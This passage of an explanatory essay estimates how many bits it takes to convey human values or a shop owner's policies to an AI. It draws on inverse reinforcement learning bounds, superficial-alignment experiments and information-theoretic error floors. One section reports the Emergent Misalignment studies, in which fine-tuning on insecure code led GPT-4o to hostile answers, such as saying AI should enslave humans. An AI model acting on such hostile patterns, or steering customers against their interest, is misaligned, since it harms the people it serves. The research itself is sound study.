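The inborn part can be this small because it doesn't have to contain a person's values. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, distinguishes human values from their generators, a relatively simple process that takes in a great deal of data from the world and produces values. Wentworth argues that if we understood the generators, we could give an AI system similar data and let it arrive at human values itself, with about as much variation as there is among people raised in similar surroundings.

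This is compatible with Yudkowsky's thesis, which is about the values themselves. It also means neither the genome nor the pseudocode limits how many bits an adult's values contain. Modern people have much the same genes as people in the Stone Age but want different things. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that everything an adult likes and desires would take millions or billions of lines to describe. At 40 bits a line, one million lines come to 40 million bits and one billion to 40 billion.

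*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* gives a reason to think experience adds so much. People learn the concept of death, and it probably forms in a different place in each brain, so the genome can't simply contain a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. The same is true of other values that involve learned concepts.

Memory tests give a rough idea of how many bits experience could add. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reports the psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimates, based on how well people remember texts, pictures and words. They range from 0.5 to 3.4 billion bits over a lifetime, at least as many as the conserved part of the genome holds. Most of these memories have nothing to do with values, but the tests also miss habits and feelings that people can't report. The brain's synapses could store far more, about 470 trillion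 bits if there are 100 trillion of them at 4.7 bits each, but as with adapters, their capacity is a poor guide to how much they actually hold.

Wentworth's approach would spare people from dictating any of this, but developers would first have to identify the generators and decide what counts as similar data. An AI system doesn't have a childhood, feel pain or depend on other people for food, and any of these may shape what people come to value.

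### From a shelf of manuals to a library

Dearnaley also asks how much a system would have to read before people could trust it with a task such as curing cancer. The lower estimates are based on what human caretakers know. A zookeeper can keep a species alive with the knowledge in about ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, which Dearnaley estimates at 100 megabits to 1 gigabit. Parents can raise children with something like 100 megabits of learned knowledge.

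For the upper estimate, Dearnaley imagines 100 such books on each of 100 subjects, from medicine to sociology. This library would hold 100 gigabits, or perhaps 1 terabit with illustrations. That total is about right for text stored at 8 bits per character. At one bit per character, the words alone would come to about 30 gigabits. Dearnaley gives the range as 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, but the separate estimates appear to be in bits, which would make both ends of the range eight times smaller.

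Much of this 10,000-fold range comes from the standard the system has to meet. The zookeeper's books are enough to keep animals alive, though often not to give them a very good life, while the library covers most of what people know about living well. Both figures assume a reader who understands books, and Dearnaley doesn't count the information in the language model the system uses. A reader who didn't know the language would have to learn it too, but that would add relatively little. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* cites an estimate of about 12 million bits for everything a speaker knows about a language.

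| What the estimate covers | Basis | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn drives | 5,000 lines of pseudocode | 200,000 |
| Looking after one species | 20 large books | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Inherited traits | Conserved part of the genome | 490 million |
| Everything a person remembers | Tests of memory | 0.5 to 3.4 billion |
| Inherited traits | Whole genome | 6 billion |
| Everything an adult likes and desires | 1 million to 1 billion lines of pseudocode | 40 million to 40 billion |
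| How to treat people well | 10,000 large books | 100 billion to 1 trillion |

At 10 bits per second, a person could type out the first item in under six hours. The lower figure for the library would take nearly 1,400 years of full-time work.

Dearnaley disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much accuracy is needed. Yudkowsky has compared values to a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend. Dearnaley replies that some facts about caring for people matter much more than others. A doctor who believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds is dangerous however much else they know, but most medical facts matter far less. On this view, bad parents may get about 90% right, and accuracy beyond 99% separates good parents from perfect ones. A learner who started with the essentials could then do reasonably well with a small part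 of the total.

Their disagreement comes largely from what the learner does with its knowledge. Parents and zookeepers mostly do what others have done before, so they rarely run into gaps in their knowledge. A system that searches for extreme outcomes is much more likely to find a gap, as the Outcome Pump does. Dearnaley partly allows for this, noting that more of the details are essential when an opponent is looking for mistakes or when engineers push a design close to its limits.

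### Ten dimensions or a thousand

Another approach is to count the separate quantities that determine what people want. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution made human motivation depend on only a few quantities, and that AI systems can learn human values only because of this. Values that depended on 1,000 quantities would take an impossible number of examples to learn.

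The argument rests on a formula by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner watches an expert and assumes that the expert's reward function is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features might include which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The learner has to perform nearly as well as the expert without being told the weights. Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to see m demonstrations, where

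m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε is how far the learner may fall short of the expert, and δ is the chance that it falls short by more than ε. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, with 0.9 corresponding to looking about ten steps ahead and 0.99 to about 100. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 120 million demonstrations for ten features and 21.2 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that learning values with 1,000 dimensions would be hopeless.

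But the formula shows only that 21 billion demonstrations are enough, which leaves open the possibility of learning from a hundred. The post's main text treats the larger figure as a minimum, although its footnote correctly says "it suffices".

Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed very few demonstrations. In one, a learner searching for rewards on a grid with 64 features came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. With the post's settings, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations. In another, the learner picked up each of five driving styles from a single two-minute demonstration, using 15 features. Abbeel and Ng judged the imitation by eye because they had no true reward function to score it with.

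The post also sets a much stricter standard than the 10% tolerance it describes. Its ε = 0.1 applies to the total reward, which can reach 100 over the longer horizon, so the allowed shortfall is only 0.1% of the maximum. If we instead allow a shortfall of 10% of the maximum, the formula gives 2.1 million demonstrations for 1,000 features, whatever the horizon.

Syed and Schapire later proved a similar guarantee in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), but with the number of demonstrations growing only with the logarithm of the number of features, k. They believe that this part of their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

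| Calculation | Enough for 10 features | Enough for 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, post's settings, about 10 steps | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Abbeel and Ng, post's settings, about 100 steps | 120 million | 21.2 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, shortfall of 10% of the total | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, shortfall of 10% of the total | 10,800 | 19,100 |

The last row ignores some smaller sources of error. In it, having 100 times as many features less than doubles the number of demonstrations.

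Counting bits gives a minimum number of demonstrations. Specifying 1,000 independent weights to the nearest 1% takes about 6,600 bits if all values are equally likely. If each demonstration carried 10 bits about the weights, the learner would need at least 660 demonstrations. *Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* shows a related result for a system that learns to answer questions. The number of demonstrations its method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible reward models, which is also the number of bits needed to identify one of them.

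### Few dimensions can need a long description

Even if only ten features matter, a complete description of human values has to specify the features as well as their weights. Abbeel and Ng's learner already has the features and only has to find out how much each one counts. Ten weights to the nearest 1% take 66 bits, but a learner can't use them without knowing what the features are.

One commenter on the 2026 post argued that values must be simple because researchers can often control whether a language model behaves badly by changing one or a few directions in its internal activity. Another replied that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number works inside the model because the rest of the model already contains the concept.

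The first commenter accepted much of this, but pointed out that the model's size still sets a limit. A model with 8 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits, and its approximation of goodness must fit in that space along with everything else it stores. This limit leaves room for nearly all the estimates above. It applies to the model's approximation of goodness, which may leave out things that people care about.

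The post proposes a test of whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, a learner's predictions of people's choices should improve quickly for the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that. InstructGPT's labels carried an estimated 0.36 bits each. At that rate, 150 comparisons carry 54 bits, or about five for each of the ten weights, so the figure of 150 is plausible. But a positive result would show only that the learner had few weights left to find, not how many bits had gone into the features.

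These two counts differ in the shop example. Suppose every owner's 40 policies follow from two traits, generosity and caution, each on a scale of 1 to 100. An assistant that knows how the traits affect each policy needs only about 13 bits from an owner. Someone has to explain the traits first to an assistant that doesn't know this. Just stating whether each trait favours a yes or a no on each policy takes 80 bits, twice as many as listing the 40 answers. The assistant can reuse the explanation for every shop, so it starts to save bits with the fourth owner.

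## How much a shared prior shortens the message

An assistant that knows how generosity and caution affect a shop's policies needs about 13 bits from a new owner instead of 40. Pretrained language models have far more background knowledge, because their training text includes what millions of people wrote about shops, customers and almost everything else. The better a model can predict a person's intention, the fewer bits the person has to send.

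### Why the prior has to do most of the work

People can send an AI only kilobytes or megabytes of instruction. A 20,000-word charter carries about 15 kilobytes, and a year of full-time instruction at 10 bits per second carries 9 megabytes, or 72 million bits. The largest estimates assume that a learner without a prior needs a library on how to treat people well, which would take at least 100 billion bits. A year of instruction would supply less than 0.1% of that.

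If an intention takes that many bits, the learner must already have the other 99.9% of them, or it will get things wrong. This subtraction gives the amount that the prior has to contain, but doesn't show that any model's prior contains it. An intention as small as the shop's 40 policies can be conveyed without relying on a prior.

Pretraining can supply the missing information, because the training text is also a message, one that a great many people wrote earlier. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studied SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on about 8 trillion tokens. At roughly 3 bits per token, that text carries 24 trillion bits, which would take one person more than 300,000 years of full-time work to produce. A model this small can't keep all of it, though a larger one might.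 At about 4 bits per parameter, SmolLM3 has room for some 12 billion bits, or 167 years of one person's instruction.

Most of that text is about people in general. It can help the assistant predict what shops usually do, but the owner still has to say what this shop does differently.

### Paying for the exceptions

Suppose the shop assistant guesses all 40 policies before the owner has said anything. It gives each guess a 95% chance of being right, and 95% of them are. Confirming a right guess then takes −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.07 bits, and correcting a wrong one takes −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits. On average, two guesses are wrong, so the owner needs 8.6 bits to correct them and 2.8 bits to confirm the other 38. The total is about 11.5 bits instead of 40, three quarters of which are for correcting the two wrong guesses.

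In practice, the assistant could list its guesses and the owner could name the wrong ones. Naming one of 40 policies takes 5.3 bits, so naming two takes 10.6, and the owner also has to signal that the rest are right. The owner has to read 40 guesses, but people read faster than they compose instructions. An owner who can accept two wrong policies on average doesn't have to send anything.

| Exceptions the owner has | Bits needed | How often the assistant expects this many |
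|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 13% |
| 2 | 11.5 | 28% |
| 5 | 24.2 | 3% |
| 9 | 41.2 | 0.01% |

An owner with nine exceptions has to send slightly more than the 40 bits that an assistant with no prior would need. An assistant that reserves its short codes for typical shops has only long ones left for unusual shops. People with uncommon wishes therefore gain the least from a shared prior, and some have to send longer messages than they would without one.

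The message also gets longer when the assistant is overconfident. If the assistant is 95% sure of each guess but only 80% of its guesses are right, the owner needs about 37 bits on average. If it were 80% sure, with the same accuracy, the owner would need only 29.

### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how short a message can be when the receiver has a pretrained model. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. For a task T and a score δ,

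C(T, δ) = the smallest length of any program P whose average score on T is at least δ

If the program may also use a model with parameters θ, the complexity becomes C(T, δ | θ), which is usually much smaller than C(T, δ). The difference is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

They proposed this definition to settle a dispute about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format and style to use. Zhou and colleagues put the hypothesis forward in 2023, after turning a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. Critics objected that terms such as "knowledge" and "abilities" were too vague to test. Under the new definition, the hypothesis becomes the claim that access to a pretrained model greatly shortens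 the program needed for many tasks.

No procedure can find the shortest program in every case. But any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound, because the shortest one can't be longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways:

| Type of program | What it contains | What it does before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compressed training examples | Unpacks the examples and trains the model on them |
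| Parameters | The values of a trained adapter | Adds the adapter to the model |
| Prompt | A compressed prompt, usually with worked examples | Unpacks the prompt and places it before each question |

The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus its data or adapter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not count the model or standard software libraries, which they treated as already available to the receiver. The model itself compresses the examples and prompts, so text that it predicts well takes up little space.

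### From half a kilobyte to a megabyte

The experiments used SmolLM3 and two versions of another open model, Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The tasks were solving GSM8K word problems, translating English to French, and following instructions that a program can check, such as "do not use commas".

Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. One of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with reference translations. Following instructions took longer programs, and the models did best with slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25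 megabytes).

Most of the shortest programs were prompt programs, for which the script alone takes 3,704 bits. If both half-kilobyte programs were of this type, the prompts themselves took up only about 650 bits in mathematics and 290 bits in translation. At 10 bits per second, a person could produce either prompt in about a minute, while the 151-kilobyte program would take 33 hours.

An upper bound also depends on how short a program one can find. Other researchers had compressed the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model to about 1 bit per parameter, which would come to 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. But the complete set of mathematics examples takes only about 30 million bits, and anyone who has the examples and the original model can repeat the training. Compressing the changes directly therefore gives a figure about a hundred times too high.

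These program lengths are what an ideal sender could achieve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on as many as 395,000 mathematics examples and tried a range of settings to find the best adapters, but they counted only the size of the finished program. A shop owner can't search through thousands of adapters for one that expresses a refund policy, and may have no way to score them, so the owner might need to send far more information than the shortest program contains.

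The tasks also have answer keys, reference translations or checkable rules. The figure of 151 kilobytes is for school mathematics and is not an estimate for human values. Even on mathematics, the adapted model got more than a fifth of the problems wrong. Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't estimate how long the programs would have to be without a pretrained model, so they don't know how many bits the model saved.

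### What post-training adds to the prior

After pretraining, developers usually post-train the model on instructions, worked answers and feedback. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the experiment with models at different stages of training, post-training greatly shortened the programs.

With a randomly initialised version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, no program solved more than 1.1% of the word problems. With the pretrained version, the best program solved 67.6% and took about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best score of 58.4%. That is about the size of the whole model, so the program must have replaced nearly every parameter. The post-trained SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and for all the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) did little better than shorter ones. The paper's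 conclusion gives a lower figure, less than a kilobyte.

Post-training moved information from the message into the prior. SmolLM3's developers post-trained it on 37.5 billion different tokens, or about 150 gigabytes of data. Some of it came from the GSM8K training problems and from instructions with the same kinds of rules as the test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the result. A short message is enough for tasks that the developers prepared the model for, which are unlikely to include following a shop's unusual policies.

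### Sending answers to a receiver that learns

Program length measures how much someone has to send. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how much of what is sent the model turns into knowledge that helps with new cases. They explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and agree on exactly how to train it. Both have the same questions, but only Alice has the answers.

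Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers without sending him billions of parameters. They start with copies of the same model, and Alice has a list of answers to train on. She encodes the first answer using the probabilities the model assigns. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it. They repeat this for each remaining answer, using the updated model. The answers take fewer bits as the copies improve.

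Some of the bits Alice sends concern details that remain unpredictable even after training. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the number of bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new answers, n:

excess description length = bits Alice sent − n × average bits per new answer

Suppose Alice sends 100 yes-or-no answers in 60 bits, and the finished model would still need 0.3 bits for each new answer. The excess description length is 60 − (100 × 0.3) = 30 bits. If the answers came from coin tosses, Alice would need 100 bits to send them and another 100 bits to send 100 more, so the excess would be zero. Bob's copy of the model might have memorised every toss, but that wouldn't help it predict the next one.

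Excess description length weights a rule by how often it applies. A rule that matters for one question in 1,000 adds about a thousandth as much as a rule that matters for every question and is equally helpful each time it applies. If the shop owner taught the assistant what to do when a product catches fire, the measure would barely change, however much the owner cared about that rule.

Donoway and colleagues also argue that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits about which rule is correct. As with the shop owner's one-word replies, an unlikely label can do this, but labels can't provide more than one bit on average. At one point they claim that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be larger than the label's own entropy. That is impossible, and one of their own propositions correctly gives the label's entropy as an upper limit.

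### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Training can elicit an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. The two can look the same, because a model that has an ability but has never used it may start with the same score as a model that lacks it.

Donoway and colleagues' companion study, *Bits That Count* (2026), used excess description length to distinguish eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. In elicitation, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of the model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Each further example contributed less than the one before in elicitation, but in teaching the contributions grew for a while before they shrank.

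Donoway and colleagues explain this growth using tasks that have many separate parts. Suppose each customer question involves one of the shop's 40 policies, chosen at random. An assistant that knows none of them would need to see about 171 answered questions, on average, before every policy had come up. Until then, it couldn't answer questions about the policies it hadn't seen. An assistant that already knows the usual policies needs examples only for the exceptions.

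The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that changed the prior but kept the task the same. The researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. The main task then behaved like elicitation and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many parameters training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits and 10,000 hold at most 160,000. These amounts are small, as in the 13-parameter experiment, but going from half of the gap to 95% took far more bits than closing the first half.

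### Is it only style?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the original hypothesis on tasks with objective scores, including mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. As they fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on more examples, scores kept rising according to a power law, with each doubling of the number of examples multiplying the score by about the same factor.

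They then sorted the models' mistakes by type. Most of the improvement in format came with the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall with more examples. This suggests that 100 examples are enough to teach a model the format of an answer but not enough for it to reach its best performance.

Another of their experiments shows how easily people could miss the difference. They trained one copy of Llama 3 on 1,000 general chat examples from the dataset that Zhou and colleagues had used, and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The chat-trained copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics-trained copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the chat-trained copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained copy's only 0.24% of the time. For questions with several reasoning steps,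 it favoured the mathematics-trained copy.

Raghavendra and colleagues also point to facts that no prior could contain. The Llama 3 model they used had a knowledge cutoff of March 2023, so someone had to supply anything that happened later. They found that models trained in multi-step reasoning made better use of these facts.

Lambert raises a different objection in his Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, although he thinks post-training mainly elicits what a model can already do. He sees style and ability as linked, since a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning changes its style and also solves more problems. He notes that the main argument against his elicitation view comes from the very large fine-tuning datasets of earlier open models, which seemed to teach specific skills.

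Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept Raghavendra's results but interpret them differently. Their definition includes the target score because the last few points can take any amount of information. Half a kilobyte took the largest Olmo model to 72.2%, and about 300 times as much added only six points. Both groups' results suggest that the first part of the improvement takes few bits and the rest takes many.

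The more of a person's intention a model can predict, the less the person has to tell it. A shop owner who wants polite, well-organised replies needs to say little, because the model's pretraining data contains millions of examples. If the owner also wants to send a bakery voucher with every late refund, they have to say so, because the model can't predict that from pretraining.

### A shared sense of what is similar

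A prior can also shorten the message by making each bit of feedback apply to more cases. If someone tells a household robot off for stealing sweets, it should also avoid stealing bicycles. Whether it does depends on whether it treats the two actions as similar.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study shared priors as representational alignment, which is how far two learners agree about which things are alike. In the simplest version of their model, a learner predicts the score of an untried action by multiplying the score of a tried action by the similarity between the two. Suppose stealing sweets scores −10. A learner that rates stealing a bicycle as 0.8 similar expects a score of −8 and avoids it. A learner that rates it as 0.1 similar expects only −1, and may have to try it to learn its actual score.

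To test this, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of morally significant actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. Language models also rated the similarity, and the researchers gave each set of similarity ratings to a simple learning program that could not change them. For 1,000 steps, the program chose among 25 of the actions and received a score based on the human ratings. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

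The programs whose similarity ratings were closer to people's earned higher scores and chose fewer immoral actions, both during learning and on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with ten human values, including honesty and fairness, and saw the same pattern except for how difficult people found an action. For difficulty, human-like similarity had no significant effect on new actions. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

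In simulations, a learner with badly mismatched similarity ratings did worse than one that used none, so a wrong prior can make feedback less useful than no prior. The experiment with people used a small set of actions and averaged ratings from English speakers in the United States, and the programs were far simpler than a language model. The results support the idea that shared concepts make human values easier to learn, but they don't show how many bits those concepts would save in a real system.

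### Pointing at a concept

Wentworth took this idea much further in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He argued that different learners tend to form many of the same high-level concepts, such as "tree", because these concepts summarise the information that is useful for predicting the rest of the world. If human values are a concept of this kind, a system that learns to predict the world will form the concept without anyone describing it, and people would only have to indicate which concept they mean.

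Pointing to a concept that a model already has takes few bits. If the model has a billion concepts and assigns each an equal probability of being the one people mean, selecting one takes log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 30 bits. At 0.36 bits each, 100 comparisons would provide 36 bits, which is in principle enough. So estimates that human values take many bits to describe in full don't rule out a short message.

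There is some evidence that models represent what people prefer. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the internal states of 47 open models distinguished answers people preferred from answers they rejected. The models that distinguished them more strongly also did better on six standard tests, with a correlation of 0.76. Post-training can strengthen the distinction while hardly changing how much the model represents about its input overall. But preferences between chat answers cover only a small part of what people value, and the correlation doesn't show whether a system would act on what it represents.

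A bigger difficulty is that the labels may fit a neighbouring concept better than the intended one. Suppose people label 1,000 pairs of answers and get 16% of them wrong. A learner using the concept "the better answer" needs about 0.63 bits per label, or 630 bits, to account for the mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the concept "the answer that raters will choose" can't predict them either. If they follow a pattern, it can, and it then encodes the labels in fewer bits overall unless the concept itself takes more than 630 extra bits to describe.

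### When a short message selects the wrong pattern

A model trained on the internet also contains patterns that nobody would want to select. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

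None of the training examples mentioned enslaving anyone. They fitted both a narrow pattern, in which the assistant writes insecure code, and a broad one, in which it acts against people's interests. When two patterns fit the examples equally well, the prior decides between them. Suppose the model's prior probability is 1 in 1,000 for the broad pattern and 1 in 100,000 for the narrow one. The broad pattern then remains 100 times as likely after training, even if the developer intended only the narrow one.

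The harmful pattern can also fit in a small update: Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the same effect with a single rank-1 adapter. The same prior lets a few bits produce either a helpful assistant or a hostile one.

Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile in general. The reason added only a few words to each request, but it made general hostility a poor explanation of the examples.

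The shop owner could have the same problem with ordinary replies. Suppose all the owner's example replies recommend the expensive kettle because the cheap one is out of stock. An assistant that sees only the replies may learn to steer customers towards whatever costs most. If the owner adds "the cheap kettle is out of stock", the assistant has a better explanation for the replies and is less likely to learn that habit.

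## What error remains when the channel is too narrow

A shared prior reduces the number of bits a person has to send, but the person may still send too few. Suppose an assistant with no prior knowledge needs 40 bits about the shop's policies and receives only 20. It will make mistakes, and we can calculate the fewest it could make. That minimum depends on whether the owner needs every policy to be right or wants as many right as possible.

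### Twenty bits for 40 policies

Fano's inequality gives the smallest possible chance of error for a learner that has to pick one of M equally likely intentions. Suppose the learner picks wrongly with probability P. To correct it, someone would need at most 1 bit to tell it whether its pick was right and, when it was wrong, at most log₂ M bits to name the right intention. The uncertainty left after the signal is therefore at most 1 + P log₂ M bits. It also equals log₂ M − I, where I is the mutual information between the signal and the intention. Together, these give

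P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

For the shop, log₂ M is 40 and I is 20, so the assistant gets one or more policies wrong at least 47.5% of the time.

Most ways of sending 20 bits do far worse than the limit. If the owner always sends a row of 20 ones and zeros, about a million possible messages have to cover 1.1 trillion possible sets, so the assistant gets the whole set right about one time in a million. An all-or-nothing channel comes close to the limit. If a complete form arrives half the time and nothing arrives otherwise, the assistant also receives 20 bits on average, but it gets the set wrong only 50% of the time.

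For single policies, the limit comes from rate-distortion theory. When yes and no are equally likely, the fewest bits per answer that leave a share D of the answers wrong is

R(D) = 1 − H(D)

where H(D) is the entropy of a question whose two answers have probabilities D and 1 − D. Twenty bits for 40 policies is half a bit each, which corresponds to D = 11%. Ideal coding could therefore get about 89% of the policies right. An owner who states 20 policies and lets the assistant guess the rest gets only 75% right.

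| Bits that arrive | Smallest chance that the whole set is wrong | Policies right with ideal coding | Policies right when the owner states some and the assistant guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.5% | 79% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 47.5% | 89% | 75% |
| 30 | 22.5% | 96% | 87.5% |

No single scheme achieves both of the limits in a given row. The all-or-nothing form nearly reaches the limit for the whole set, but on average gets only 75% of the policies right. A scheme that gets 89% right almost never gets all 40. The owner has to decide which kind of mistake matters before choosing how to use a narrow channel.

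### How many comparisons would be enough

If each comparison between two draft replies conveys an estimated 0.36 bits, the owner needs at least 112 comparisons to convey 40 bits. If the assistant already guesses 95% of the policies correctly, the owner needs to convey only 11.5 bits, which takes at least 32 comparisons.

Both figures assume perfectly chosen comparisons, and simpler schemes need many more. With three comparisons per policy (120 in total), a majority vote gets each policy right 93% of the time, which leaves two or three of the 40 wrong on average. With nine comparisons per policy (360 in total), there is still about a one-in-four chance that at least one policy is wrong.

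The figure of 32 is even harder to reach. If the assistant is already 95% sure of a policy, a noisy comparison that tests only that policy carries about 0.08 bits, because the assistant can usually predict the answer. To get 0.36 bits, the owner needs a question whose possible answers are about equally likely, such as whether the assistant has guessed all 13 policies in a group correctly.

The simplest scheme is for the owner to make one comparison for each of the 40 policies, and the assistant then gets 84% of them right. No other use of 40 equally noisy answers could get more right on average, because each comparison carries about 0.37 bits before rounding down, and at that rate the lowest achievable error rate, D, is 16%. But the chance of getting all 40 right is less than one in 1,000.

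### Cao's floor

Fano's inequality is also the basis of the main result in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a preprint that lists no journal or conference. Cao uses it to derive a level of error that no learning method can get below.

The derivation starts with a chain from what the person wants, to their judgement, to their feedback. The narrower of the two links sets a limit, C, on how much the feedback can convey about what the person wants.

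Cao then lists M possible targets and pairs each with an action that suits it. The action's loss is at most ε on its own target and at least ε + Δ on every other target, so Δ measures how clearly the targets differ. In the shop, the targets are the 2⁴⁰ possible sets of policies, and the action paired with each set is to follow it. If any mistake counts as complete failure, ε is 0 and Δ is 1.

Cao also assumes that we can read from any action which target it best suits, and that an action suited to the wrong target costs at least ε + Δ. The average cost is then at least ε + Δ times the chance of picking the wrong target. Fano's inequality gives the smallest possible value of that chance, so

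average cost ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

If the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero. With C = 20, the shop's floor is again 47.5%.

Cao also rearranges the formula to find the capacity that a given error target requires. To keep the chance of a wrong set to 10%, the owner needs a channel of at least 0.9 × 40 − 1 = 35 bits. Each additional independent policy raises this minimum by 0.9 bits. Cao concludes that systems meant to serve many different values need proportionally more capacity, where log₂ M measures the complexity of those values.

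The floor is much lower when mistakes can be partial. If error is measured as the share of policies that are wrong, two sets may differ in only one policy, so ε + Δ falls to 1/40. With 20 bits, Cao's formula gives a floor of 1.2%, while rate-distortion theory gives 11%. Cao's example of rankings has the same weakness. Two rankings of nine answers may differ in just one of their 36 pairs, so the floor can't exceed 2.8%, even though a random ranking gets half the pairs wrong. The formula is correct in both cases, but it greatly understates the error. Listing fewer targets that differ more could raise the floor, though it also lowers log₂ M.

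### Whether more labels can help

Cao's formula doesn't include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that collecting more of them cannot by itself lower the floor. But more noisy labels do help with the shop's policies, since nine comparisons per policy give better results than three.

The difference arises because each label in Cao's derivation has its own target. The learner sees one signal and has to identify one target, and when the paper considers m labels, it draws their targets independently. A label about one target therefore carries no information about any other, so a thousand labels are no more help in identifying a given target than one.

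The shop owner's policies stay the same from one comparison to the next. If one intention governs all the labels and each label has its own random errors, m labels can carry up to m times as much information as one. The floor on the chance of getting the whole set wrong then becomes

1 − (mC + 1) / log₂ M

At 0.36 bits per comparison, Fano's lower bound on the probability of error is 96.6% after one comparison, 61.5% after 40 and 25.5% after 80. The bound reaches zero at 109 comparisons. From there on, Fano's inequality no longer rules out zero error, but it doesn't guarantee it either.

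Cao's conclusion does hold in some situations, such as when each of 1,000 customers asks the assistant for something different in one short message. The other 999 messages may help the assistant learn what customers usually want, but they can't tell it what a particular customer left out. In Cao's proof, other messages don't even help the learner find out which targets are more common, because all targets are equally likely and the learner already knows this.

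The conclusion also partly holds when the loss occurs in the person's judgement. Suppose the owner forms one mistaken opinion about refunds and bases every label on it. However many labels the owner gives, they can carry no more information about what the owner really wants than that opinion does. Cao instead assumes that errors are independent across labels. Whether more labels will help therefore depends on whether the person's mistakes vary or repeat.

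Cao pairs the floor with an upper limit on error, using a standard result from learning theory. With m labels, the true error is at most the training error plus

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

with probability 1 − δ. Here K measures how far training moves the model from a prior chosen in advance. Cao shows that K is on average at most m times the capacity of a label, plus some other terms. If we put that maximum into the formula, m cancels out and the added error is at least √(C/2), with C in natural units of 1.44 bits. At 0.36 bits per label, that is 35 percentage points, however many labels there are. Above about 2.9 bits per label, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

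More labels can still help, because K can be far below its maximum. With a 208-bit update to a model, K is at most 144 for any number of labels, so the added error keeps shrinking as the number of labels grows.

### A floor that is assumed

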